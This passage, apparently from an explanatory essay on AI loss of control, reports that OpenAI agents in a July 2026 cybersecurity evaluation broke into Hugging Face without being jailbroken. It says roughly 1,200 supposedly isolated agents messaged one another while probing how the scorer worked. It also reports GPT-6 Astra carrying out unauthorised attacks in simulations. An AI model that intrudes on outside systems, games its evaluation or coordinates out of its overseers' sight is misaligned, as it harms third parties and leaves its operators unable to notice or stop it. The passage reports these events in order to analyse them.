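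The clearest recent case of the second kind occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had jailbroken them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

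The incident is better evidence of a loss of control than most jailbreaks are. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company found out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI ran the agents and could have stopped them at any time, but for a week it didn't know it needed to. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards introduced emergency safeguards and kept its largest reinforcement-learning run on hold.

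A count of successful jailbreaks can't show how often models will exceed their instructions. The two problems may share a cause, since training shapes a model's behaviour in familiar situations and leaves its behaviour in other situations uncertain. If so, models that are easier to jailbreak should also exceed their instructions more often. GPT-6 Astra doesn't fit that pattern well. In OpenAI's tests it refused many more cyber jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations.
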